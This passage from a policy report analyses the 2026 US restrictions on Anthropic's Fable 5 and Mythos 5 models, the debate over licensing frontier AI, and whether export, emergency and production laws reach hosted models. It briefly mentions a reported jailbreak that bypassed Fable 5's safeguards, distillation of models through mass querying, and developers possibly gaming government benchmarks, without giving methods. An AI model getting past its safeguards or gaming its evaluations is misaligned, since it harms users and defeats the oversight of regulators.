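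- The law would guard against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and procedural, judicial and structural safeguards would limit the agency's discretion.

Developers would also have to secure their model weights and report serious incidents promptly. Amodei thinks stricter rules may become necessary if models become more like nuclear material than aircraft, but he does not want to write those rules yet.

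Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Sacks repeated that charge in August, according to Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026). Sacks called Anthropic's strategy "regulatory capture", meaning that it frightens the government into adopting rules that only Anthropic can easily meet. Amodei answered that the company tries to write proposals that slow down frontier developers and favour smaller ones.

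The thresholds support Amodei, because a start-up would be exempt until it had earned or spent a great deal, while Anthropic would be covered at once. Sacks has a better case on published weights. Nobody can recall them, so a regulator would have good reason to treat them more strictly than hosted models, and that would benefit Anthropic, which sells hosted access. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models, but that gives a regulator no way to judge one.

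In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress will have to provide "meaningful standards and a defined process". He finds the legal basis for the June order at least plausible, unlike that for the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label. But he is troubled that the letter contained no standards and came out of disputed technical facts and "personality conflicts".

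The AI policy newsletter Transformer reaches a similar conclusion out of concern for safety. In April, when the White House could only object to wider access to Mythos, Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* argued that private companies should not decide alone how to deploy such capabilities, but that officials had neither a specific legal power nor a threshold for using one. It also warned Trump's supporters that they would like this discretion much less if Democrats won in 2028. After the June order, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* conceded that a licensing regime might be necessary but said "this is no way to do it". Officials had acted without formal tests or agreed thresholds, stretched a law meant for something else, and withdrawn a product that customers were already using. Their feud with Anthropic also left their motive in doubt.

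Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes abuses that such discretion might allow. A president could secretly let the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election and shut out its Democratic counterpart. The president could also block one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family had invested, or demand changes to what a model tells its users as a condition of approval. Conner concedes that the June action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

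So he would let the executive restrict a model, but only temporarily. The government would have to disclose what it had done, the company could go to court, and Congress might be able to overrule the decision. He wants these limits to apply to restrictions on open-weight models as well, whatever legal authority a president relies on. Disclosure would make favouritism harder to hide, and a judge could ask for the evidence that Anthropic says it never received.

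Conner's temporary power would also fill a gap in Amodei's proposal. Government testers had tried Fable 5 before its launch, but Amazon reported the bypass only afterwards. A proper third-party assessment takes time, and if a statute allowed a block only after the assessor had finished, officials who believed the alarming reports on 12 June could not have acted that day. A temporary power would have let them act at once and defend the decision in court soon after.

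### Keep the state out of launch decisions

The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in The Free Press that the June order was "the kind of move that could cripple AI progress" in the United States and beyond. He disclosed that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board. He thought the government had crossed a line by declaring a model too dangerous for unrestricted use, and that it was debatable how dangerous a partly jailbroken Fable 5 could be.

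The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that export controls, the tool the government used, could work. Officials who control hardware exports can track serial numbers, inspect storage sites and visit the buyer. A hosted model has no storage site to inspect, and its users register with an email address, can hide their location with commercial software, and can pass its answers to anyone. R Street goes too far in concluding that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, since governments have long applied them to software and technical knowledge. A developer could also check passports before opening accounts, although many customers would hate it. But R Street is right that no such system existed on 12 June.

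R Street's argument about precedent is harder to answer. It says that because one administration has used an export letter against an AI model, any later one can do the same to a company that becomes "inconvenient", without having to demonstrate harm, and that foreign governments will conclude they cannot rely on American models. R Street also points out that the president had just issued an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing and cut a planned 90-day government review to 30 days because industry leaders feared delay. Ten days later, his administration imposed a stricter control with less process. R Street asks for frameworks "durable and predictable enough" that other countries want to build on American AI. A good statute might fit that description, so R Street objects more to arbitrary power than to rules.

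Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, sets out a much fuller alternative in *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, and by the Foundation for American Innovation. He published it on the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, and disclosed that he would soon go to work for OpenAI. He calls the government's system licensing in all but name, but he also thinks the administration is not "directionally wrong" to worry about catastrophic risks. He objects that nobody, officials included, knows what a developer must do to get permission. He expected the government to refuse every request for a general launch until someone wrote a standard. The government instead cleared both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within two weeks, but it published no standard, so the next developer still could not know what would count as safe enough.

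Ball wants broad launches for four reasons. Developers recover much of the cost of training a model in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. Investors are paying for data centres on the assumption that American companies can sell to almost the whole world, and he thinks limits on access could set off a market panic that spreads to energy and heavy industry. Developers also need large numbers of real users to find where safeguards fail and where they block harmless work. Finally, people who fear AI and people who welcome it should both worry that, if only a few organisations get the best models, they will probably be the ones that already have the most money and power, including the federal government.

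Ball recommends auditing the companies instead of giving the government control over launches. Congress would turn the states' transparency laws into federal law, and private auditors would check whether each frontier developer followed its own published safety framework. The government would license the auditors, perhaps with separate ones for cyber risks, biological risks and the use of AI to build better AI. Ball prefers private bodies because they can pay specialists more than the civil service can, buy computing power quickly, and win the trust of foreign regulators. National security agencies could still test models, but they would not act as the regulator.

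Ball focuses on companies because he thinks models are poorly suited to regulation. A developer produces many models, may soon change their weights every day or for every user, and can do dangerous things with a model it never launches. Thresholds based on training compute also go out of date, because a capability that needs an enormous training run today will need a much smaller one in a year or so. Ball expects this to happen with Mythos too. This is a real problem for the numbers in Anthropic's proposal, although a yearly review would help.

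Ball admits that his auditors would at first only hold companies to promises the companies wrote themselves. He answers that nobody yet knows how to write a better standard, and that auditors who work inside the companies would learn how. He also leaves open whether certification would be compulsory or would be optional and bring rewards, such as protection from lawsuits or access to government contracts. Withdrawing a compulsory certification could shut a company out of the industry, which is a greater power than blocking one launch. If certification were optional, a company could give up the rewards and launch anyway.

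### OpenAI, Sacks and others who do not fit one view

OpenAI complied with the government's request in June but objected to it in the same announcement. It said that such limits keep the best tools from developers, defenders and foreign partners, and that it had agreed because this seemed the surest way to a broad launch within weeks. Although it also wanted a "repeatable process" for later models, its policy proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, would not give the state a veto. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI would have an evaluator examine models but not let it block deployment. OpenAI therefore accepts government testing but resists having to get permission to launch, which puts it closer to Ball than to Amodei.

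Sacks is the hardest person to place, because his defence of the June order came in the middle of a long campaign against government control:

- In May, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), which cites Politico, he told Trump that voluntary testing could turn into de facto licensing.
- On 8 June, four days before the order, he warned on television that an "FDA for AI", modelled on the agency that approves medicines, could cost America its lead over China (Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* has the interview).
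- After officials limited GPT-5.6, he wrote that the country would depart from Trump's pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", in a post quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).
- In July a strong new Chinese model, Kimi K3, prompted him to write of federal pre-approval and other curbs, "This is how you lose the AI race." Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reads the post as a possible reply to Anthropic's proposal.
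- In August he said that a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, would leave models waiting in line for approval.

These statements are easier to reconcile than they look. In July Sacks favoured "permissionless innovation" with risks handled "in a targeted way". An order that addresses one reported flaw and ends when the company fixes it could count as targeted, whereas a rule that every powerful model must wait for approval could not. On that reading, he could support the action against Fable 5 and dislike the limits on GPT-5.6, where officials were reacting to what the model could do. But a targeted order also frightens other companies. Once the government has forced one developer's models offline, a competitor will probably ask before it launches its own, and companies will then be waiting for approval, as Sacks fears, even though no rule requires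 it.

In August he wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, whereas "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". Yet the June order let one cabinet secretary decide who could use a frontier model. Amodei argues in his essay that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and that each needs checks on its power.

In early June, Mowshowitz preferred the executive order on voluntary testing to doing nothing, although he warned that it gave the president enormous leverage. Three weeks later he called the White House's control over GPT-5.6 close to the worst possible policy, but he still favoured regulating frontier models and wanted people to start drafting a law. Some investors take a similar position for commercial reasons. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that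 "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

### The questions that divide the views

Much of the disagreement comes down to six questions, some about law and some about facts.

1. *Does the executive already have the legal power?* Loveless thinks export law is broad enough. Rozenshtein finds the theory plausible but doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export. The government's purpose may matter as well. According to Transformer, Amodei reportedly told Lutnick that the order meant Anthropic could not keep the model up, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If so, he used a rule about foreigners to take a product away from Americans. Without a sound legal basis, even people who feared Fable 5 would have to ask Congress for a new power.

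2. *Can a developer really say no?* Ball and Conner both think that the testing arrangement is voluntary only in name. If they are right, the United States already has a licensing system, and the choice is whether to give it published rules or dismantle it. If a company could refuse without suffering for it, there would be less for a statute to repair.

3. *What does the Constitution allow?* Courts might treat a ban on launching a model as a ban on speech. That would threaten emergency orders, but it could also limit what Congress can enact, however careful the procedure. Conner's example of officials who demand changes to a model's answers is the kind of case in which a free-speech claim would be easiest to make.

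4. *How great is the danger, and who measures it?* Sacks speaks of a working cyberweapon and Anthropic of minor bugs, and the case for acting within hours is much stronger if Sacks is right. During the June talks the two sides were reportedly developing common benchmarks for jailbreaks, which would record how far someone had got past the safeguards, which capabilities this exposed, and what the practical consequences were. Agreed measures of this kind would be useful under any of the three views.

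5. *Does a block achieve anything?* A pause can help if defenders use the time, even if rivals soon catch up. Sacks replies that Chinese developers will not pause. Mowshowitz adds that limits of this kind slow launches but not research, since the developer goes on building its next model at the same pace. That may be acceptable to someone worried about criminals with a chat account, but it does little for someone worried about what happens inside the company.

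6. *Could a statute do better?* Amodei himself concedes that regulators often lack the information they need. He also says that Anthropic's own voluntary safety rules have shown how a fixed list of requirements can absorb most of a company's effort while major risks turn up elsewhere. Anthropic can rewrite its rules when that happens, whereas Congress would find it much harder to amend a law. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI start-up, told Axios that developers might also learn to game whatever benchmarks the government chose. Supporters of a statute therefore need a way to update the tests quickly without giving officials back the open-ended discretion that the statute was supposed to remove.

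## Does export control law cover the use of a hosted model?

Rozenshtein found the June order plausible under export law but doubted that the law reaches people who only use a model over the internet. Nearly all of Anthropic's customers use its models that way, so most of the order depends on whether he is right. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks what is exported when a model answers a prompt in real time. It might be the weights, the computation or the capability itself. The existing rules fit a transfer of weights well but are hard to apply to the use of a hosted model. The government has reasonable arguments for applying them to hosted models anyway, but most of these would support a narrower order than the one Lutnick signed.

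### What Congress authorised

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) is the main US statute on exports of "dual-use" items, meaning civilian goods, software and know-how that also have military or similar uses. The act, as printed in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021), directs the president to control the movement of "items", which covers commodities, software and technology. It also lets him control what Americans do anywhere in connection with a few specific dangers, such as missiles, biological weapons and foreign military intelligence services.

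Under ECRA, "export" includes sending an item out of the United States "in any manner", and releasing or transferring technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The word "includes" normally leaves room for things that Congress did not list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose tighter wording for its own rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* uses "means" in its definition instead. It also explains that this part of the rules shows how far BIS has used its legal authority, not how far that authority extends. So BIS may be able to cover more by changing its regulations, but in June Lutnick applied them as they stood.

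A company needs a licence only if it exports or transfers an item that is subject to the EAR and a rule requires a licence for that particular transaction. Most everyday exports are subject to the EAR, but no rule requires a licence for them, so an American firm can usually sell ordinary software to a Canadian one without a licence.

### How an "is informed" letter works

ECRA provides the legal basis for an "is informed" letter in a clause on telling people individually, "by specific notice", that they need a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop exports of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, and a broader public restriction often follows. The letters are quick, and because they are private, the foreign buyer gets no warning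 to stock up.

Nobody disputes that shipping chips to Shanghai is an export, so a letter about chips only has to add the licence requirement. In June Lutnick used the same kind of letter to cover hosted use of a model, which BIS had long treated as not an export. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described this as extending laws about transfers of technology to the "mere usage" of a model. Because a letter can require a licence only for something that is already an export, the order was valid for hosted use only if hosted use already counted as one.

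### The two legal grounds in the June letter

According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick cited two sources of authority. One is 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), the part of ECRA on emerging and foundational technologies. The other is 15 CFR 744.22(b), the part of the EAR on military intelligence.

Section 4817 allows "interim controls", such as informing a person that they need a licence, but only on technology that the government has identified through a particular process (FindLaw reproduces the full text). Several departments must take part in that process. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology and how controls would affect its development in the United States, and the public must have a chance to comment. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies* describes BIS's decision to keep the identification process but stop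 labelling each technology as "emerging" or "foundational", because the labelling had delayed some controls.

According to S&P Global, Kessler testified in July that the letter had needed no interagency review. He may be right about "is informed" letters in general, but his testimony weakens this ground because section 4817 requires an interagency process first. The four House members who questioned Lutnick on 18 June had already asked, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), whether the department had followed the required process and, if not, on what basis it claimed to bypass it. The government could reply that some earlier exercise had identified advanced AI in general, but it would then have to show that the description covered Mythos and Fable. Without such an identification, section 4817 gave Lutnick no power to act.

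Section 744.22, the rule on military intelligence, requires no such process. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may require a licence for "specific exports" of any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will serve a listed country's military intelligence. The countries are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus a few under heavy US restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea. BIS also names specific organisations, including Russia's GRU.

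### A rule about some countries and an order about all of them

Lutnick's order covered every destination and every foreign person. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis to the worry about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

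The government's best answer relies on the word "diversion". The regulation covers items that may reach a listed intelligence service "wherever located", and a GRU officer can open an account through a server in Toronto or under a borrowed name. If neither Anthropic nor BIS can tell that officer from a real Canadian, BIS might argue that every foreign account carries a risk of diversion. The argument has some force for Fable 5, which almost anyone could use. It is weaker for Mythos 5 because Anthropic had vetted the organisations that used it, although the White House reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had gained access anyway.

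But a GRU officer can borrow an American's account just as easily, and the order left Americans in the United States free to use both models. Every use by every foreigner is also hard to describe as "specific exports", and the order is hard to reconcile with ECRA's policy of using export controls "only to the extent necessary". BIS reviews applications under section 744.22, a rule meant for spies, with a presumption of denial, which a hospital in Toronto would have faced if it wanted to use Mythos 5 to check its own software.

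A narrower order would have had firmer legal support. ECRA's power over Americans' activities does not require an export, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already used it. Its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* requires licences for certain activities of Americans in connection with foreign military intelligence, even when the items involved are not subject to the EAR. Under such a rule, BIS could probably forbid Anthropic to serve the GRU without showing that the model had been exported. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed extending these controls to other military and intelligence users. None of this would have let BIS forbid Anthropic to serve ordinary customers in Canada or Ohio.

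### What the regulations count as an export

Section 744.22 applies only to exports, reexports and transfers, so even an order limited to Chinese users would have had to show one. Lutnick relied on the EAR's ordinary definitions, according to the list of provisions in HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The important ones are these:

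- An *export* is an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, in any manner. This covers software in any form.
- A *deemed export* is "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. It leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people cannot easily read.
- *Technology* is information "necessary" for the development, production or use of an item.
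- A *"release"* happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone passes these on in speech or writing.

The legal term "foreign person" differs slightly from the "foreign national" in Anthropic's description of the order. It excludes permanent residents of the United States and some protected groups, such as refugees, so an engineer with a green card could have kept working with Mythos 5.

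The EAR does not apply to technology or software that has been published, meaning made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exception, but that seems doubtful because Fable 5's subscribers received only the model's answers, and Mythos 5 was not open to the public. The exception fits OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b much better, since anyone can download its weights. Publishing a model's weights therefore takes them outside the EAR, but offering access to a model kept on the developer's own servers does not.

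Congress also barred Commerce from using ECRA to restrict certain exports that the emergency-powers statute IEEPA protects, including "informational materials". Two sections of ECRA incorporate this limit, although Harvard Law Review describes it as missing from the EAR. Legion, an Anthropic customer, has argued in a lawsuit that the limit covers Fable.

In January 2009, BIS advised that renting out computing power over a network is not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the customer no commodity, software or technology (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). The provider therefore need not ask about nationality. According to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud, Stays in the Cloud*, BIS added in 2011 that a foreign engineer can maintain a provider's servers without causing a deemed export of the customers' data. The engineer's access to other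 controlled technology could still need a licence.

The third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), covers the case closest to the use of a hosted model. In it, foreigners run a program on an American server without downloading it, sending in data and getting processed data back. BIS found no export of software, but noted that there "may be export of technology in this context".

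Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out that this is odd, since a foreigner uses Photoshop on an American server just as he would use a copy on his own disk. The objection is fair if a control is meant to keep a capability from someone. BIS could also argue that a model that writes exploits is nothing like the services it considered, and it warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to a different answer. But companies have relied on the three opinions for years, and Mayer Brown noted that they were still on the BIS website at the end of June, more than two weeks after Lutnick's first letter.

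### Four recipients of the same model

Suppose a developer keeps a model's weights on a server in Virginia, and BIS sends the developer a letter worded like the one in June.

If a French engineer in California on a work visa handles the model's weights, the developer almost certainly needs a licence. She would learn very little by reading billions of numbers, but the definition of an export also covers "otherwise transferring" technology, and the file would let her run the model. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls. One unresolved question is whether weights fall under the exclusion for object code, which they resemble in that computers use them and people cannot read them. If they do, the developer would need no licence for her. According to the Harvard Law Review, however, access to weights is probably a release of technology.

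The government's case is weakest for a user such as a Brazilian accountant in Ohio who types questions into the hosted model. Because he is in the United States, only the deemed-export rule could apply, and he sees neither weights nor source code. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that merely seeing an item briefly, or having potential access to technology, is not necessarily a "release". The developer could need a licence for him only if using a model counts as releasing it, or if one of the answers he receives is itself controlled technology. If use does count, his employer could also be making a deemed export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that a company might do so whenever its own software passes a foreign employee's request to the model, even if the employee never logs in to the model.

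*A customer in Toronto uses the same service.* The answers cross a border, so the government can use the broader definition of export, which has no exclusion for object code. But the item named in the letter is the model, which stays in Virginia, so under the 2014 opinion no software has left the country. The developer would need a licence if the answers are technology, or if BIS abandons its opinion and treats use as equivalent to delivery. The customer's nationality would make no difference, because the June letter covered "any destination worldwide".

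If the developer sends the weights to a data centre in Ireland, it has transmitted an item out of the United States and needs a licence, whether the weights count as software or technology. BIS makes an exception for sending or storing securely encrypted data abroad, as long as no third party gets the means to decrypt it and nobody deliberately stores it in certain embargoed countries. That would allow a backup copy but probably not a working service, since the servers have to decrypt the weights to run the model.

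A letter confined to weights would therefore have covered the engineer and the data centre without requiring Anthropic to switch anything off for its customers. But it would have done nothing about a jailbreak. Rozenshtein also points out that it might have shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

### The government's arguments for controlling use

A rival can copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights, by sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. This method is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has repeatedly warned that foreign developers such as DeepSeek use it. If the answers let a foreigner rebuild the technology, the government can argue that providing access to the model amounts to releasing the technology. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials feared distillation by the China-linked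 group.

Harvard Law Review replies that BIS leaves object code out of the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to source code, slowly and with difficulty. This is a good reply for the accountant in Ohio but not for the customer in Toronto, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. A better reply for both is that distillation takes an enormous number of questions. The risk could therefore justify limits on heavy or suspicious use, but it does not explain why a developer should need a licence before an accountant asks one question about a spreadsheet.

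Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, that the model's answer is itself the export. If a model writes something that helps a foreigner carry out a cyberattack, the answer may be "information necessary" to develop or use attack software that the EAR already covers. The customer plainly receives the answer, so "release" is not in doubt, and BIS left room for this theory in 2014 when it mentioned possible exports of technology. The theory would apply whether the foreigner is in Toronto or Ohio. It is probably the government's strongest legal argument for controlling at least some uses of a hosted model.

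However, it does not match what Lutnick wrote, which named the models but no particular kind of answer. Mayer Brown and Harvard Law Review both note that he did not identify which controlled items the models would help someone develop or use. Most answers, such as emails, summaries and ordinary code, could not qualify. The government would therefore have to defend a complete ban as a precaution, by arguing that safeguards sometimes fail and any foreign user might then get a dangerous answer. As Rozenshtein notes, the case then depends on whether Anthropic's safeguards were good enough, which the two sides had disputed all along. A precaution against answers that nobody has yet received is also hard to reconcile with BIS's view that potential access is not a release.

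Anthropic could also reply that the customer is the exporter. In 2009 BIS decided that when a customer runs a program on a provider's computers and takes the results abroad, the provider is not the exporter. But this argument is much weaker for a developer whose own model writes the exploit, because the customers in the 2009 decision brought their own programs and the provider could not see what they ran.

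The EAR's rules on software keys may also help the government a little. Under a provision that BIS added in December 2024, a key that lets someone use software needs the same authorisation as the software. Customers who connect their programs to a hosted model identify themselves with an API key, a secret string of characters. If the developer needs a licence to export the model, perhaps it also needs one to send such a key to Toronto. But the provision seems to be meant for ordinary software licences, where the key unlocks or renews a copy that the customer has, and an API key only gives access to a service. The argument would also fail for a foreign national in Ohio, because the deemed-export rule covers only technology and source code.

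### How the government has treated weights and remote access elsewhere

Before the June letter, BIS had written one rule specifically for AI models, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It set worldwide controls on the weights of advanced closed models, meaning those with unpublished weights (JD Supra 2025). The rule could also cover weights that a foreign company had produced abroad with controlled chips, including versions that someone had later trained further, but it did not cover conversations with a model. BIS classified weights as technology, under category 4E091 (the E stands for technology), which supports the view that the developer needs a licence for the engineer in California.

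Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. Two days earlier, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule, and it did not enforce it. Rozenshtein and Harvard Law Review both treat the rule as gone from then on, but Pillsbury explains that it stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations because Commerce had not formally repealed it. BIS's own copy of the regulations still contained a control on foreign-made weights in April 2026. So when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the regulations still included a rule about weights that his department had said it would rescind, and he relied on a much broader claim about models.

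Meanwhile, on 12 January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that BIS does not consider cloud computing services to be exports, and that the bill would let it regulate remote access to an item as well as the item's export. The official summary on Congress Docket defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item through a network from a different location. That would cover both the customer in Toronto, if she is a foreign person, and the accountant in Ohio. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the government would first have to determine that use of the item could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

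Lawler (2026), the bill's sponsor, said in *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House* that under existing law, physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". Five months later, Lutnick acted as though the controls did cover remote access.

Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that BIS lacks the power, since the House would otherwise have had little reason to grant it. The inference is reasonable but has limits. Only the House had passed the bill. Latham & Watkins (2026) described it as waiting for a Senate committee, and FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) was still urging its passage on 25 June. Legislators also sometimes write a law to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have. The bill's supporters mostly talked about Chinese companies renting American chips, not about people asking a model questions.

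The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dealt with some of those chip rentals by regulation in November 2026. It explained in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop companies from getting round its limits through data centres in third countries. Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries (National Law Review, 2026). Whether a company needs a licence to send a chip to Norway can therefore depend on who will use it remotely from Shanghai. BIS had used a similar method in January, when a rule in the Federal Register on chip sales to China required buyers to screen their customers and prevent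 unauthorised remote access.

In November, BIS controlled remote use by attaching the licence requirement to the chip, without calling remote use an export. This came close to regulating the service itself, because a foreign data centre that already has the chips may need permission if it starts to serve a restricted customer. But the EAR already counts a change in how someone uses an item within a foreign country as a "transfer". BIS has no similar basis for controlling a model hosted in Virginia, because the weights never go abroad and no foreign data centre changes how it uses them.

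BIS may have chosen the safest legal route for chips without conceding anything about models. But when it had time to write a regulation, it started from the movement or changed use of a physical item, as it always had. The November rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including category 4E091, so BIS ended the year without the only published category it had created for model weights. It made its much wider claim, about the use of models, in Lutnick's letters to Anthropic.

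### What would settle the question

Lutnick's later letters did not settle the question. In his 26 June letter, which Axios published, he still described the listed organisations' access as exports and deemed exports that no longer needed a licence. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models but kept the legal theory, using the same terms and referring to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as Fox Business reported.

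A court could decide the hardest issue, whether use of a hosted model is an export, although ECRA limits how far courts may review Commerce's decisions. It might instead strike down a letter like the one in June without resolving that issue, by finding that section 744.22 cannot support a worldwide order or that Commerce had skipped the process in section 4817. BIS could then send a better-prepared letter about users in China, which would raise the issue again.

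BIS could answer this question by regulation. Mayer Brown suggests that the agency publish technical thresholds in 0Y521, a temporary category for items it has not yet permanently classified. Publishing them would show developers which models worry the government, but it would not make hosted use an export. For that, BIS would have to change its definition of "export" or "release" and explain what remains of its three cloud opinions. BIS could defend the change by pointing to the word "includes" in ECRA's definition of "export". Opponents would answer that everything Congress listed after that word involves something passing from one person or place to another, whereas a hosted model stays where it is.

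The Remote Access Security Act, or a law like it, would be the clearest solution, because Congress can give BIS the power that the agency claimed in June. BIS would then have to show that a particular model poses a serious risk, but would no longer have to argue that the model had been exported. Without such a law or a court ruling, a developer that receives another letter can test the government's theory only by serving foreign customers and risking prosecution, or by suing while its model stays offline.

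## Other existing US powers: emergency, production and procurement law

If courts decide that using a hosted model is not an export, officials who want to stop a launch will need a power other than export controls. They could try emergency economic powers, a 2019 order on technology supply chains, the Defense Production Act, or the government's leverage as a customer. The question for each is whether it could lawfully be used to stop an American company from offering its own model to more customers, including Americans.

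### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the law behind most US sanctions. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president can then prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

IEEPA has an advantage over export law for blocking foreign customers, because the government does not have to show that anything was exported. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some "cloud-based services", as Harvard Law Review points out. A president could probably forbid Anthropic from serving the Russian military or a named hacking group, wherever the model's weights are stored. But the Treasury has no close equivalent of the "is informed" letter that Commerce sent in June.

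Sales to American customers are much harder to block. A Chinese hacking campaign could count as a foreign threat and justify the emergency, but the president could prohibit a particular deal only if it involved a foreign interest. When a hospital in Ohio buys access from a company in San Francisco, there is no such interest. Government lawyers might argue that the developer's foreign investors are enough, but most large American companies have foreign investors, so that theory would let a president ban almost any sale in the country.

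In February 2026, the Supreme Court rejected a similarly broad reading of IEEPA. It held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the president's power to "regulate" imports under the act does not let him impose tariffs. The ruling does not directly protect a developer, because the act also lets the president "prohibit" transactions, and a ban on access is a prohibition. But the majority refused to read a vast power into general words that no president had used that way in almost fifty years. Three of the six also wanted clear authorisation from Congress for a power of such economic importance. A president who used IEEPA to decide which Americans may use an American product would face the same objections.

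IEEPA also has an exemption, the Berman Amendment, that stops the president from restricting the import or export of "informational materials", even indirectly. Congress had books, films and similar works in mind. In 2020, Trump tried to use IEEPA to ban the video app TikTok, but two federal judges blocked him, partly because a ban would have cut off the material that users exchange. The ban failed even though TikTok's Chinese ownership made the foreign interest obvious. Congress passed a separate statute in 2024 to force a sale.

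Legion relies on this exemption in its lawsuit over the June order. Whether Fable 5 qualifies is uncertain, because the Treasury applies the exemption only to material that already exists at the time of the deal. The model generates its answers after the customer asks, which helps the government's case. The weights exist beforehand, but a developer that sells hosted access does not send them to anyone. The exemption would therefore probably protect a developer more if it publishes its weights, as the exception for published software does in export law. Under both laws, the government has the least power over the publication of weights, which cannot be reversed.

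### The 2019 order on technology supply chains

Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed under IEEPA in May 2019, lets the Commerce Department stop Americans from buying or using information and communications technology from suppliers under a foreign adversary's control. In 2024 the department used it to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The department could probably also use it to ban a chat service run by a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek.

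The order does not suit a case like Anthropic's, where the supplier is American and the worry is who the customers are. Harvard Law Review notes that the order's drafters had imports in mind, not exports, and that agencies using it must identify a foreign adversary. Because the order depends on IEEPA, IEEPA's exemption for informational materials also limits it.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, so that the military could get what it needed from civilian industry. Under the act's priority power, an agency can put a rating on an order, which the supplier must then accept and fill ahead of unrated orders. The act covers services as well as goods, so the government could probably place a rated order for time on the servers that run Mythos. If that left too little capacity for other customers, they would have to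 wait, and the act would protect Anthropic from their claims for damages.

A rated order would have addressed the April concern about computing power more directly than objecting to access for 70 new organisations did. But it only gives the government priority over other customers. The government has to pay for what it orders, and the developer can add servers and sell the rest of its capacity to anyone. A criminal with an account would still be able to use the model, but would get slower answers.

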